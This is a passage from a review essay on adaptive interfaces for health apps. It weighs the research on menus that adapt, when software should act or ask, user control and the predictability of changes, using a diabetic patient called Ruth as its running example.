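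Participants' speed with the adaptable menu depended on when they used it. Those who used it second or third were 27 to 29 seconds faster with it than with the adaptive menu, and about as fast as with the static one. Those who used it first were 42 seconds slower with it than with the static menu. Five of the 27 participants either did not customise or seemed not to understand how, and four of these five had started with the adaptable menu. Those four had not yet seen a menu with useful items at the top, so they may not have realised why they should make one. Designers who want patients to arrange their own screen might therefore show them a finished example first.

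The block times exclude the time spent customising, which averaged 142 seconds. Participants who customised saved 26 seconds per block compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need five or six blocks to recover that time, or about five months at the assistant's pace.

Only four participants preferred the static menu, although it was the fastest on average. Sixteen thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu. Fifteen found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and only one said this of the adaptable menu. Fifteen people liked the adaptable menu best and eight preferred the adaptive menu, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people want a personalized menu than that they want to personalize it themselves.

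The adaptive menu's poor result also depends on what it is compared with. Before customisation, the adaptable menu was in effect an ordinary Word menu with nothing at the top. Participants took 411 seconds with it in the first block, against 354 seconds with the adaptive menu. So the adaptive menu was slower than a perfect fixed layout, but apparently took 14% less time than an ordinary one. Findlater and McGrenere report no significance test for that difference, and the adaptive menu started with the ideal four items, which gave it an advantage. Even so, before using their result to argue against automatic adaptation, a designer should check how good the fixed alternative is.

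### Menus that changed only once

Ten years earlier, split menus had looked much better. For *Split Menus*, Sears and Shneiderman (1994) recorded which fonts people chose at the University of Maryland and at a NASA centre. After four weeks, they moved the most popular fonts to the top of each menu and kept that order for five weeks. Average selection times fell by 17% at NASA, and by 27% and 58% in the two word processors at Maryland. Of the 13 users who gave an opinion, nine preferred the split menus and one preferred the alphabetical ones.

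These savings leave out part of the effort of adjusting to a change, because the researchers excluded the first 20% of selections with the new menus as practice. That is reasonable for office workers who will use a menu for years, but for a patient who opens an app briefly each day, the practice period could last for weeks.

Sears and Shneiderman also worked out a way to predict the time saved before anyone changes a menu. They assumed that people move the mouse straight to items they know, and estimated that each doubling of such an item's distance from the top adds about 0.20 seconds. For unfamiliar items, people read down the list, and each place further down adds about 0.06 seconds.

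If the eleventh item in a 15-item menu accounts for 24% of selections, moving it to the top saves 0.24 × 0.20 × log₂ 11, or about 0.17 seconds on the average selection. But every other item moves down one or two places, partly because of the dividing line, which adds about 0.07 seconds and leaves a net gain of 0.10 seconds. When the popular items were already near the top of a menu, the formula predicted a loss, and the researchers' laboratory experiment found no benefit from splitting the menu.

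Findlater and Gajos explain the conflict between the 1994 and 2004 results by how often the menus changed, which was once in the earlier study and as often as every selection in the later one. This probably accounts for much of the difference, since people can learn a new order only if it stops changing. But the studies also used different baselines. The earlier one compared split menus with alphabetical lists, and the later one compared an adaptive menu with an ideal split menu.

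In one experiment from *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006), eight people pressed a series of toolbar buttons as quickly as they could. One version copied likely buttons to an extra toolbar. Another moved them out of pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which shifted the buttons around them. Participants were significantly faster with the copying version than with an unchanged interface. The moving version should have saved the most clicks, but its advantage over the unchanged interface was too small to be certain.

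The suggestions' accuracy mattered here too. When a useful copy was available, people used it 93% of the time if the system was right in 70% of cases, but only 81% if it was right in 30%. Because people ignore some shortcuts and others slow them down, Gajos and colleagues warn against judging a design by its theoretical savings. The break-even rule has the same weakness if designers guess the times instead of measuring them.

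Findlater and Gajos describe further retests, including one that varied accuracy and predictability, which are hard to separate. Another found that adaptive split menus helped people more on a screen the size of a handheld organiser than on a desktop screen, because small screens take more work to navigate. This is encouraging for phone apps, although a small screen also has less room for copied menu items.

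### When the routine breaks

People in these menu experiments mostly repeated familiar selections. Lavie and Meyer (2010), in *Benefits and costs of adaptive user interfaces*, also tested situations to which the system had not adapted. Their participants drove a simple simulator while doing tasks on an in-car information system, which worked at one of four levels from manual to fully adaptive. The researchers timed the tasks and measured how much the car's position in its lane varied.

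Full adaptivity helped everyone in routine situations, and helped older people most, but in unfamiliar situations it substantially increased mental workload and performance suffered. Intermediate levels of adaptivity kept people involved and helped them become more proficient at both routine and unfamiliar tasks, although Lavie and Meyer warn that these levels can also cause problems in unfamiliar situations.

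Findlater and Gajos report that, in later experiments, highly accurate menus made people efficient but less aware of the functions they had not used. In a follow-up study, high accuracy also made people perform worse on new tasks.

A new symptom or a changed treatment may put patients in the same position. This is an inference, because these experiments did not involve patients using health apps. Suppose Ruth's doctor moves her from tablets to insulin. She now needs the glucose log several times a day, as well as a dose record that she has never opened. The app has adapted to her old habits, so it guesses wrong more often, which lowers *p* in the rule. She also takes longer to find the functions she needs, because the app has kept unused ones out of her way, and this raises *c*.

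Average accuracy over a month could easily hide the extra effort an adaptive app causes after a change in treatment, since most days are routine. Suppose the app saves a patient three-quarters of a second on each of 19 ordinary mornings, or about 14 seconds in total. One 15-second search on the twentieth morning, when the patient is already coping with a new treatment, cancels that out. Designers should therefore calculate the break-even point separately for the days after a change in treatment.

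### Fitting the screen to a person's abilities

Automatic changes can be wrong more often and still save effort when the original screen is hard to use. Someone with a tremor might need 8 seconds to hit a small button and 4 seconds to hit a large one. If a wrong guess adds 4 seconds, the break-even accuracy is 4 / (8 + 4 − 4), or 50%, compared with 75% for Ruth.

SUPPLE, a system that Gajos and two colleagues described in 2008, builds an interface by fitting the layout, size and structure of its controls to the user's device and measured abilities. Findlater and Gajos summarise an evaluation with 17 participants. Those with motor impairments strongly preferred the interfaces SUPPLE made for them, and were faster and more accurate with them than with the manufacturers' standard ones. Participants without impairments were also faster with SUPPLE's interfaces, but gained less and preferred the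 look of the standard ones.

SUPPLE adapted each interface only once, at the start, so its users did not have to keep relearning the screen. It is therefore good evidence for fitting a health app to a patient's abilities when she first installs it, but weaker evidence for refitting the app whenever her hands get better or worse, because she would have to relearn each new layout.

### Menus that predict a doctor's next entry

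Clinicians face a similar trade-off when they enter data. A general practitioner recording a consultation may have to find a diagnosis and then a drug in long lists. *Mediface* (Warren, Davidovic and colleagues, 1998) describes an interface meant to make this quick enough not to disturb the doctor's conversation with the patient. The interface offered hot lists, which are short menus of likely entries.

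Warren (1996), in *Intelligent data entry for physicians by machine learning*, developed hot lists of drugs from 3,085 records of past consultations. The system used the problems a doctor had already entered to predict which of 332 drugs was the right one. A list of 12 drugs included it just under 70% of the time. Warren's later paper, *Intelligent Split Menus for Data Entry*, used data from 113,000 visits and reported more than 70% for drugs and diagnoses. He concluded that hot lists should make doctors more efficient if their existing method took at least 3 seconds per item.

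Suppose that reading the hot list and choosing from it takes *t* seconds, whether or not the item is there. A hit then takes *t* seconds in total, and a miss adds *t* seconds to the normal time *b*, so the break-even rule becomes *p* > *t* / *b*. With 70% accuracy and a normal time of 3 seconds, the list saves time only if the doctor can deal with its 12 items in less than 2.1 seconds. The people in the experiment by Tsandilas and schraefel needed at least that long on average to pick out one of four or eight highlighted countries. A doctor who knows the drugs well may be faster, but would have little time to spare.

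Shorter lists take less time to read but more often leave out the item the doctor wants. Warren (2001), in *Cost/benefit based adaptive dialog*, therefore varied the length, offering an item only if the chance that the doctor wanted it justified the time it took to read. He found that these lists were more accurate per item than lists of fixed length. For example, if an extra item takes 0.15 seconds to read and would save 3 seconds, it should have at least a 5% chance of being the right one.

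Warren tested his lists by simulating data entry, so the hit rates measure how often the right item was available, not how long real doctors would take to find it. As Findlater and McGrenere point out, his cost-benefit model also assumed that users did not know the menu well enough to anticipate where items would be. That may be true of a doctor with a rare case, but not of one who prescribes the same few drugs every day and knows where to find them.

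Such simulations also cannot show whether a doctor would choose a plausible but wrong drug because it was at the top of the list. In a timing study, that mistake could count as a fast selection.

### When a rare miss can harm a patient

An average counts everyone's seconds equally, so many tiny savings can outweigh one serious injury. Suppose 100,000 people open a glucose app once a day. The app moves its tiles and is right 90% of the time, well above the break-even accuracy of 75%. With the times from Ruth's example, it saves 0.77 seconds per use, or less than five minutes per person each year.

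It also guesses wrong about 3.65 million times a year. If one wrong guess in 100,000 leads someone to overlook dangerously low blood sugar, this happens to about 36 people a year. These cases barely change the average time, because overlooking a reading may add no time.

The designer could try to include the harm in *c* by giving it a value in seconds. In this example, there is one overlooked reading per million uses, and a million uses save about 214 hours, so the calculation would approve the change if an untreated episode of low blood sugar counted for less than 214 hours. But those hours are made up of fractions of a second, spread across thousands of people who will hardly notice them.

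Functions that clinicians consider essential should therefore stay in place regardless of the time calculation, while the step count can follow the break-even rule. For functions between these extremes, whether the system should act, ask or do nothing also depends on the possible harm.

Even for harmless functions, designers should look at the slowest attempts as well as the average. Tsandilas and schraefel found that people sometimes overlooked a correctly highlighted name and searched the whole list before noticing their mistake. The researchers separated out these searches, which took more than 8 seconds, and replaced their times with shorter ones in the main analysis. Such searches made up 2.2% of the measurements, with 78 when the highlighting was 60% accurate, 36 at 80% and none at 100%. In a list of drugs or emergency contacts, these slow searches would be the first cases to investigate.

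## Choosing who starts and who approves each change

The break-even rule compares changing the screen with leaving it alone. A designer can also have the system ask first, which takes a moment of the user's attention but can prevent an unwanted change. Whether to ask depends on how likely the user is to want the change and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Five levels of initiative

Ruth zooms in most mornings, so her app could handle text size in any of these ways:

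- *The user sets it.* The app has a text-size setting, and Ruth has to find it.
- *The system suggests.* A small "Larger text" button appears at the edge of the screen. Ruth can ignore it and carry on.
- *The system asks first.* A box covers the screen until Ruth accepts or declines.
- *The system acts and announces.* The text grows, and a message tells Ruth what happened.
- *The system acts silently.* The text is larger on Tuesday, and no message appears.

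The most popular choice in the survey by Wang and colleagues was "semi-automatic", which could describe any of the three middle levels. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what happens to the screen if the user does nothing. If the system suggests larger text, the text stays small until the user accepts, whereas a change that the system announces goes ahead even if she ignores the announcement.

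A user can also start a change without working out its details. Elahimanesh, Evangelista Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Say It or Grab It?*, tested this in mixed reality, where a headset places digital objects in the user's surroundings. A cook might ask for her recipe to follow her to the fridge, and a language model turns the request into rules that the system keeps applying as she moves. In the study, 24 people controlled the display by speech, by hand, and by both, and they rated the combination highest. They preferred their hands for precise placement, and speech for distant objects or when their hands were busy. They often revised a spoken request once they saw the result.

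The experiment did not involve patients, but the approach could help people who don't know what to look for in a settings menu. Ruth could say "I can't read this" without knowing that a text-size setting exists. She would still need a way to correct the app if it enlarged the wrong thing.

The right level can differ between changes in the same app. *Supporting User Control of User Interface Adaptation with an Extra-User Interface* (2026) proposes a separate layer above the main screen where users can watch and control automatic changes. Ruth could use such a layer to allow automatic text enlargement but require her approval before any tile moves. Users who never open the settings may not open this layer either, so the designer still has to choose a sensible level for each change.

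### When to act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out a way to decide case by case whether software should take the initiative, a question Shneiderman and Maes had debated two years earlier. His example was LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When someone opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that she wants to schedule something. It then does nothing, asks her, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment.

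The choice depends on expected utility, which is the average value of an option when each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the change on this occasion, the expected utility of acting is:

*p* × (value of a wanted change) + (1 − *p*) × (value of an unwanted change)

The designer calculates the same average for the other options and picks the highest. If the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, the system should act when:

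*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

Here *L* is what the user loses from an unwanted change, and *G* is what she gains from a wanted one, both compared with doing nothing. The break-even rule is the same formula with value measured in seconds, where *L* is *c*, the time lost to a wrong guess, and *G* is *b* − *a*, the time saved by a right one.

Suppose a designer gives these illustrative values to a change in Ruth's layout:

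| Option | Ruth wants the change | Ruth does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −30 |
| Ask | +6 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth less than acting if Ruth wants the change, because she has to answer, but worth more if she doesn't, because a needless question is less trouble than a needless change. If *p* is the probability that she wants the change, the expected utility of asking is 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 2, so asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 25%. The expected utility of acting is 40*p* − 30. This exceeds 8*p* − 2 when 32*p* > 28, or when *p* is above 87.5%.

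If the system is 80% sure, asking is the best option, worth 4.4 points compared with 2 for acting. A designer who compared acting only with doing nothing would choose to act. If a wrong change loses 100 points instead of 30, acting is better than asking only when the system is more than about 96% sure.

Questions also become more annoying as they accumulate. If the annoyance lowers the value of asking by 3 points in both columns, asking is the best option only between 62.5% and 78%. If it lowers the value by more than 4 points, asking is never the best option. The designer should then make the question less intrusive, ask less often, or let Ruth give permission once for all changes of the same kind.

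The values are judgments, so a designer should check whether other plausible values would change the decision. At 60% certainty, asking is better than acting whether a mistake loses 30 points or 100, so the designer doesn't need an exact number. At 90%, the system should act if a mistake loses 30 points but ask if it loses 100, so the designer should study the harm more closely.

The designer also needs to check the probability. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 500 emails that concerned scheduling and 500 that did not. If only one in ten emails in a real inbox concerns scheduling, an email that the system scores at 90% has only a 50% chance of concerning scheduling, unless the designer corrects for the different proportions. With the values in the table, an uncorrected system would act when it should ask the user.

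Designers can also reduce the harm caused by the system's mistakes. When LookOut cannot identify the day of a meeting, it shows the relevant week instead of guessing, and the user finishes scheduling the meeting. Ruth's app could enlarge the text by one step instead of three. Horvitz also recommends timing help to suit the user's attention, so the app should wait until Ruth has logged her glucose before it asks about her tiles.

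### When the user does not answer

If someone ignores LookOut's question, it apologises and disappears without doing anything. It waits longer when the user is more likely to want help. MyUI, a European project on interfaces for older people and people who have had strokes, took the opposite approach. Peissner, Häbe and Schuller (2011), in *Adaptation concept and Multimodal User Interface Patterns Repository*, describe four ways for its interactive television system to introduce a change:

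| Pattern | What the user sees | If the user does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before | A preview and a question | The change goes ahead |
| Confirmation after | The changed screen and a question about keeping it | The change stays |
| Implicit confirmation | A pulsing icon during the change, then an undo button | The change stays |
| No dialogue | Only the change, with no undo button | The change stays |

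Even the most cautious pattern therefore changes the screen for someone who has left the room, has not noticed the question or cannot press the button in time. MyUI also treats repeated failures to respond as a sign that the user is having trouble with the interface, so the same system can interpret silence as either consent or difficulty. If a change can wait, the system should treat silence as a refusal and should not record it as a preference.

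Peissner and colleagues point out that asking users to confirm a change adds a step, which can cause problems even when they answer. Many automatic changes also come when the user is already struggling, and a changing screen can add to the disorientation. The researchers therefore propose rating each change as minor, medium or major. The system can adjust the contrast to the light in the room without announcing it, but it should clearly ask the user before switching from manual to voice control.

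The planned experiment would compare the four patterns under different conditions. Larger text, for example, might greatly help someone with poor sight but also push options she cares about off the screen. The measures included transparency, the user's sense of control, efficiency and acceptance.

In the resulting experiment, reported in *User control in adaptive user interfaces for accessibility* (Peissner and Edlin-White, 2013), the patterns made changes more transparent and controllable, and users judged that the patterns helped them get more value from the changes. Which pattern people preferred and accepted appeared to depend on the benefits and drawbacks of the change. This supports choosing a pattern for each change rather than applying one to the whole product.

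Users' abilities also matter. In earlier studies at Peissner and colleagues' Fraunhofer institute, people with weaker computer skills often preferred more confirmations and clearer notices. *Adaptive User Interfaces for People with Cognitive Disabilities* warns that automatic changes conflict with these users' strong need for consistency. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, recommends in its *Cognitive Accessibility Objective* that designers let users control when content moves or changes. For these users, an unobtrusive suggestion that stays in one place may work better than an unexpected change or a box they must answer.

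### How much control people need

People may accept an imperfect system more readily if they can adjust what it does, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this with forecasts in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model was available to help, but the researchers told everyone that it was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

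One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. In a second group, anyone who chose the model could move each forecast up or down by as much as 10 percentiles, and in a third they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they wanted.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more likely to choose a forecasting model when they could modify its forecasts, and that they predicted more accurately as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could change the forecasts made little difference. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily a lot. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again.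 Those who could make only small changes were about as satisfied as those who could change the forecasts freely, and they made better forecasts once they had received feedback.

For Ruth, this suggests offering a choice of two larger text sizes instead of a full page of typography settings. But predicting a stranger's test score is very different from using a glucose app, and the benefit in the experiments depended on the model being good. Since having some control also made people think better of the model, it could lead patients to rely on a bad one. Designers should check that a system's changes help before letting patients make small adjustments to them as a way to make them more acceptable.

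People don't always distrust algorithms at first. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. This qualifies the idea of a general aversion to algorithms, but the paper did not retest the effect of letting people adjust them. The finding may be compatible with earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which most people chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance but turned away from it after seeing it make mistakes. A patient who accepts automatic changes at first may therefore want more control after seeing a bad one.

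### When low blood sugar impairs the user

Asking for permission works only if the user can answer sensibly. In the diabetes app that Wang and colleagues describe, the emergency page appears when the patient may be too confused to answer sensibly. Horvitz's method shows how much this confusion can change the decision.

This example uses the values from Ruth's table, except that doing nothing during a real episode scores −100 points. If a patient with low blood sugar answers a question only half the time, and no answer means no change, asking during a real episode is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 100, or −47 points. Acting now is better than asking whenever the probability of a real episode is above 33%, compared with 87.5% under the original assumptions.

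The app adds an emergency button and closes off other sections at the same time, but each change needs its own decision. Adding the button takes nothing away. If a needless button counts as 1 point of harm to the patient and a needless question counts as 2, asking about the button is never the best option. Closing off sections can do more harm, because a false alarm might block a patient from her dose record or from advice on treating low glucose. A glucose sensor can read falsely low, for instance when a sleeping person lies on it. The app should show the button at the first credible sign of trouble and require stronger evidence before it restricts navigation.

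The app could introduce the restriction with a short countdown and a "Cancel" button, so that a patient who is well can stop it and a confused patient doesn't have to do anything. MyUI's rule of treating no response as consent makes sense here because waiting for an answer could be dangerous. After the countdown, a visible way back to the full app would protect anyone who missed the message.

Patients can also make the important decisions in advance, while they are well. They can agree with their clinician on the glucose level that triggers the restricted page, choose the emergency contact and decide which sections stay open. This gives them control without requiring them to make decisions during an episode. Their agreement is not evidence that the restricted page helps, so a buyer should ask for results from a proper comparison with a version that does not adapt. Wang and colleagues note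 that evaluations of adaptive health interfaces usually lack such a comparison.

### Automated insulin delivery

Some systems act too often for patients to approve each change. One example is automated insulin delivery, although it changes a treatment rather than an interface. A sensor measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the insulin that a pump delivers. At five-minute intervals, the algorithm makes 288 decisions a day. Patients therefore control the system through its settings and the meal information they enter, and seldom decide individual doses.

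Some systems need many settings, such as hybrid systems, in which the patient and clinician typically set a background insulin rate and the amount of insulin for a given quantity of carbohydrate, and the patient enters the carbohydrates in each meal. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested a hybrid system in a trial of 168 people aged 14 to 71. Among the 112 who used it, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% among the 56 who used a sensor and a pump without this automation.

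The bionic pancreas needs far less input. The patient enters her body weight at the start and afterwards announces meals without counting carbohydrates, while the device makes all the dosing decisions. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) compared 219 people given the device with 107 who continued their usual care with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the preceding months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe hypoglycaemia was more frequent with the device, at 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years against 10.8, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

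Patients can therefore benefit from automation with many settings or with few. The trials do not show which approach is better, because they had different participants, comparison groups and main outcomes. A simpler device may suit someone who finds carbohydrate counting exhausting but frustrate someone who has learned to adjust their own doses precisely.

Automation can also create work. In *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people who had started using an early hybrid system. Within six months, 28 had stopped using its automatic mode. They rated sensor calibrations, the number of alarms and the time needed to keep the system working as its worst problems. More requests for approval would have added to these problems.

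Users who stay may still want to override the algorithm. To get more insulin, some enter carbohydrates they have not eaten. This can lead to an overdose and adds false meals to the system's records. A health app encourages similar behaviour on a smaller scale if users can keep the glucose log on the home page only by opening it repeatedly. A "Keep this here" button would let them keep it there without corrupting the user model.

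### A brochure that suggests how much detail to show

A patient reading about diabetes has time to consider a suggestion. In *A User-Centric Adaption Model for Document Visualizations with Different Levels of Detail*, Tytarenko, Burtscher and colleagues describe a system that adds interactive graphics to a German health insurer's diabetes brochure. For example, the reader can click on "Insulin" in a word cloud to see the passages that mention it. Each graphic has versions with more or less detail.

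New users answer 12 questions about reading charts, and their score sets the starting level. The system then records how long they spend on each graphic and how often they click. It suggests more detail to users in the top third on both measures and less to those in the bottom third on both. A dialog box lists the proposed changes with a checkbox for each graphic, so users can simplify the word cloud, for example, and leave the others alone. They can also set every level by hand at any time.

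This arrangement suits a change that is easy to reverse and never urgent. The checkboxes are especially useful because they let readers accept only the changes they want, unlike a single "Accept all" button. But the dialog box interrupts reading, and Tytarenko and colleagues are considering less intrusive alternatives. A small "Show less detail" link beside each graphic would let readers finish a paragraph before deciding.

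The suggestions rest on weak evidence. Tytarenko and colleagues acknowledge that many clicks can mean either enthusiasm or confusion. A reader who spends little time on a graphic may have found her answer quickly. If the system defines the thirds by ranking readers, it will keep making suggestions even when everyone is satisfied. It would prompt about 22% of readers if time and clicks were unrelated, and up to 67% if they always rose and fell together.

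The researchers have tested the system only informally, so nobody knows whether the suggestions help readers understand their condition. Manual control is a necessary safeguard until someone finds out. The full text should stay available at every level, since a patient cannot ask for information about insulin if she doesn't know the brochure contains it.

### Parents, children and other caregivers

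Sometimes someone other than the user should approve a change to the screen. A parent may manage a young child's heart medicine, but the same arrangement can feel like surveillance to a 16-year-old.

Barbazi, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Growing With the Condition*, studied how these needs differ by age. They ran design workshops with 69 children with congenital heart disease at a US camp. Elementary school children relied on comfort objects and reassurance. Middle school children often communicated through someone or something else and chose carefully what to disclose. High school students wanted to act for themselves and deal directly with friends and clinicians.

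The workshops compared different children at one point in time, in 45-minute sessions, so they do not show how any one child changed or at what age a child should take over an app's settings. They do give designers a reason to plan for that handover from the start, so that families don't have to switch apps when a child outgrows one.

Designers can set separate permissions for seeing information, proposing changes and approving them. For a young child, the parent might approve all changes while the child picks colours and pictures. Later, the child could propose changes for the parent to approve, then approve most changes herself while the parent gets a notification. Eventually she would also decide whether her parent can see her data. The family and clinician could hand over control one function at a time, so that a 12-year-old controls the layout before the emergency settings.

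Children of the same age differ in maturity and health, and a teenager may want to hand some tasks back after an operation. The app could suggest a review each year and leave the decision to the people involved, although transferring tasks to a child automatically on a birthday would be easier to build.

Similar permissions can help adults. Ruth might let her daughter enlarge the text but not read her glucose records. If an illness such as dementia later affects Ruth's judgment, her daughter may need to approve more changes. Ruth can say in advance which decisions she wants to hand over, and to whom. The app should not infer from a few missed taps that she has lost the right to decide.

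### Matching the approval mode to the change

The table applies these considerations to typical changes. The modes are starting points for testing with patients and clinicians. If considerations conflict, possible harm should usually outweigh convenience.

| Change | Risk if wrong | Reversibility | Urgency | User's capacity to decide | Approval mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match contrast to the light in the room | Low | Easy | Low | Usually good | Act silently, with a setting to turn it off |
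| Enlarge text after repeated zooming | Low if nothing leaves the screen | Easy | Low | Usually good | Suggest at first; later act and announce if the user agrees |
| Move the step count | Low | Easy | Low | Usually good | Suggest; no answer means no |
| Show less detail in a health brochure | Moderate, because the reader may miss something | Easy if the full text stays available | Low | Good, but she may not know what is missing | Suggest each change separately |
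| Switch from touch to voice control | High if the user cannot operate the new mode | Hard without a touch button to switch back | Usually low | Varies; she may need time or help | Ask first; no answer means no |
| Hide the glucose log | High | Easy only if the user notices | None | She may not know the clinical reason for keeping it | Do not hide it without clinical approval |
| Show an emergency contact during hypoglycaemia | Low | Easy | High | Possibly impaired | Act and announce |
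| Restrict navigation during hypoglycaemia | Moderate to high | Easy only with a visible way back | High | Possibly impaired | Agree in advance, then act after a short countdown that she can cancel |
| Change a young child's medicine reminders | High | A missed or repeated dose may be irreversible | Varies | Child cannot decide alone | Ask the parent, within limits set by the clinician |

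## Keeping a changing screen predictable

A change that Ruth has approved can still slow her down if she cannot tell what the screen will do next. Designers can help by changing the screen according to a rule she can work out, such as always showing the functions she used last. A machine-learning model might predict her next tap more often, but she would not know why it showed one function rather than another. Designers may therefore have to trade some accuracy for predictability, or the reverse.

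### A simple rule or a better guess

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) measured the benefits of predictability and accuracy separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They recruited 23 people aged 21 to 44 who knew office software well. The screen showed each participant a picture of a button to find and click in a modified version of Microsoft Word. Every target was in a pop-up menu, and sometimes it was also among the eight buttons copied to an extra toolbar at the top right. The ordinary menus never changed.

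In the predictable version, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable version, its contents changed at random. The researchers planned the sequence of targets so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. Each participant tried all four combinations, with 60 clicks in each, and rated them on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

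| Measure | Random | Most recently used | 50% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 186 s | 188 s | 197 s | 177 s |
| Share of useful copies that people used | 79% | 78% | 71% | 86% |
| "In control" | 3.73 | 4.73 | 3.80 | 4.66 |
| "Knew when the toolbar would have what I needed" | 2.30 | 3.74 | 2.60 | 3.44 |
| "Useful" | 4.07 | 4.25 | 3.55 | 4.77 |
| "Frustrating" | 3.39 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.64 |

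Accuracy and a simple rule both made people feel significantly more in control, by similar amounts. But only accuracy made them faster or more likely to use the copies. Accuracy also made the toolbar seem more useful and less frustrating, while the simple rule had no significant effect on either rating.

The researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use, so they compared the predictable toolbar that was 50% accurate with the random one that was 70% accurate. People were faster with the random toolbar and found it more useful and less frustrating. Their sense of control was about the same with both (4.41 and 4.27), but it was 5.05 when the toolbar was both predictable and 70% accurate. Designers should therefore provide both predictability and accuracy when they can.

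In all four versions, participants could only use the toolbar or ignore it. Their ratings of control rose by almost a point even though their actual control stayed the same, so the ratings measure perceived control. A vendor's users may therefore report feeling in control because the system is accurate, even if they cannot refuse or reverse a change.

Sixteen participants repeated some of the tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked at the extra toolbar before the ordinary menus 79% of the time when it was 70% accurate, and 66% of the time when it was 50% accurate. With the random toolbar, 41% of looks were in vain, about what chance would produce, compared with 34% under the most-recently-used rule. People who understood the rule seem to have known a little better when to look at the toolbar, but the sample was too small to be sure.

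### Why random change is a harsh test

Gajos and colleagues used random change to represent the worst case, an algorithm that nobody can follow. Real learning systems are rarely that hard to follow. If a model offers the glucose log every morning and the step count every evening, Ruth can learn the pattern without knowing how the model works. A random toolbar has no pattern to learn, so an opaque but consistent system would probably reduce her sense of control by less than the full point in the experiment.

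In another respect, random change understates the problems a trained model can cause. Random errors are spread evenly, while a trained model's errors tend to cluster in situations its training data did not cover. For Ruth, these would include the week after a change of treatment, when she has already come to rely on the model.

The experiment also compared two very different kinds of change, a rise of 20 percentage points in accuracy and a shift from no predictability to a rule that most participants could describe afterwards. If a learned model were only five points more accurate than a simple rule, the simple rule might well be the better choice. The researchers left open how much extra accuracy would outweigh a loss of predictability.

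A short laboratory task also leaves out most of what makes unpredictability harmful in health interfaces. The screen showed participants which button they needed, whereas Ruth has to remember that her nurse wants a reading. The study took less than an hour, so nobody had years of habit to unlearn. Because the menus stayed where they were, a bad suggestion wasted only a glance at the toolbar. Participants often noticed that the random toolbar behaved oddly, but many assumed it was meant to help them. A patient who makes the same assumption could read a medical meaning into an arbitrary change.

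The results are a reason to consider a learned model for an optional row of shortcuts, but they don't show that a model can safely rearrange the tiles.

### Six ways to change a screen

Once a system has predicted what the user needs, it can move that item, copy it, resize it, highlight it, hide the others, or show it before the rest. Gajos and colleagues ran two experiments for their 2006 study. In the smaller one, with eight people, copying was faster than an unchanged screen. In the larger one, 26 people drew flowcharts, colour-coded quotations and edited posters in Word, using an unchanged interface and versions that copied, moved or highlighted buttons. The tasks involved too much thinking for the times to show clear differences, but the ratings and comments showed them.

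*Moving* an item shortens the path to it but disturbs the items around it. Some of the 26 participants liked finding a promoted button close to its old place. Others were disoriented when buttons vanished from menus or slid sideways. Overall, participants did not rate the moving version significantly higher than the unchanged one. Gajos and colleagues also describe a 1989 experiment by Mitchell and Shneiderman in which menus that kept reordering themselves by frequency of use slowed people down. Reordering had worked earlier in a telephone directory with more than a thousand entries, probably because nobody could learn where they all were. It may therefore suit a long list of foods in a diet app better than six tiles that a patient knows by heart.

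People rated *copying* significantly higher than the unchanged version and ranked it first overall. They thought it brought the most benefit for the least trouble. Copying helps less when the original is already easy to reach. Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues (2009) point out in *Ephemeral Adaptation* that adaptive split menus had not beaten ordinary single-level menus on desktop computers. Split menus succeeded where a copy saved people from opening a submenu or scrolling. A row of copies would therefore help Ruth most with functions at the bottom of a long page.

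*Resizing* makes a target easier to see and hit, which helped the people with motor impairments who used SUPPLE. But if one tile grows, its neighbours have to shrink or shift unless the designer has reserved room. Tsandilas and schraefel tested two lists, one that only highlighted the suggested names and one that shrank the others, and concluded that the benefits and drawbacks of each technique depend on accuracy. Findlater and Gajos add that lower accuracy affected people's error rate with only one of the two designs. Shrinking is a poor choice for someone with weak eyesight, whatever the average result, because a wrong guess makes the item she needs harder to read. Enlarging all the text equally avoids this problem.

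*Hiding* unused items leaves the least clutter on the screen, but it has the worst result when the system is wrong. Gajos and colleagues found no formal study of Microsoft's Smart Menus, only anecdotes of strong reactions for and against them. In an intensive-care experiment described below, physicians worked faster when the screen hid data, but they also missed things.

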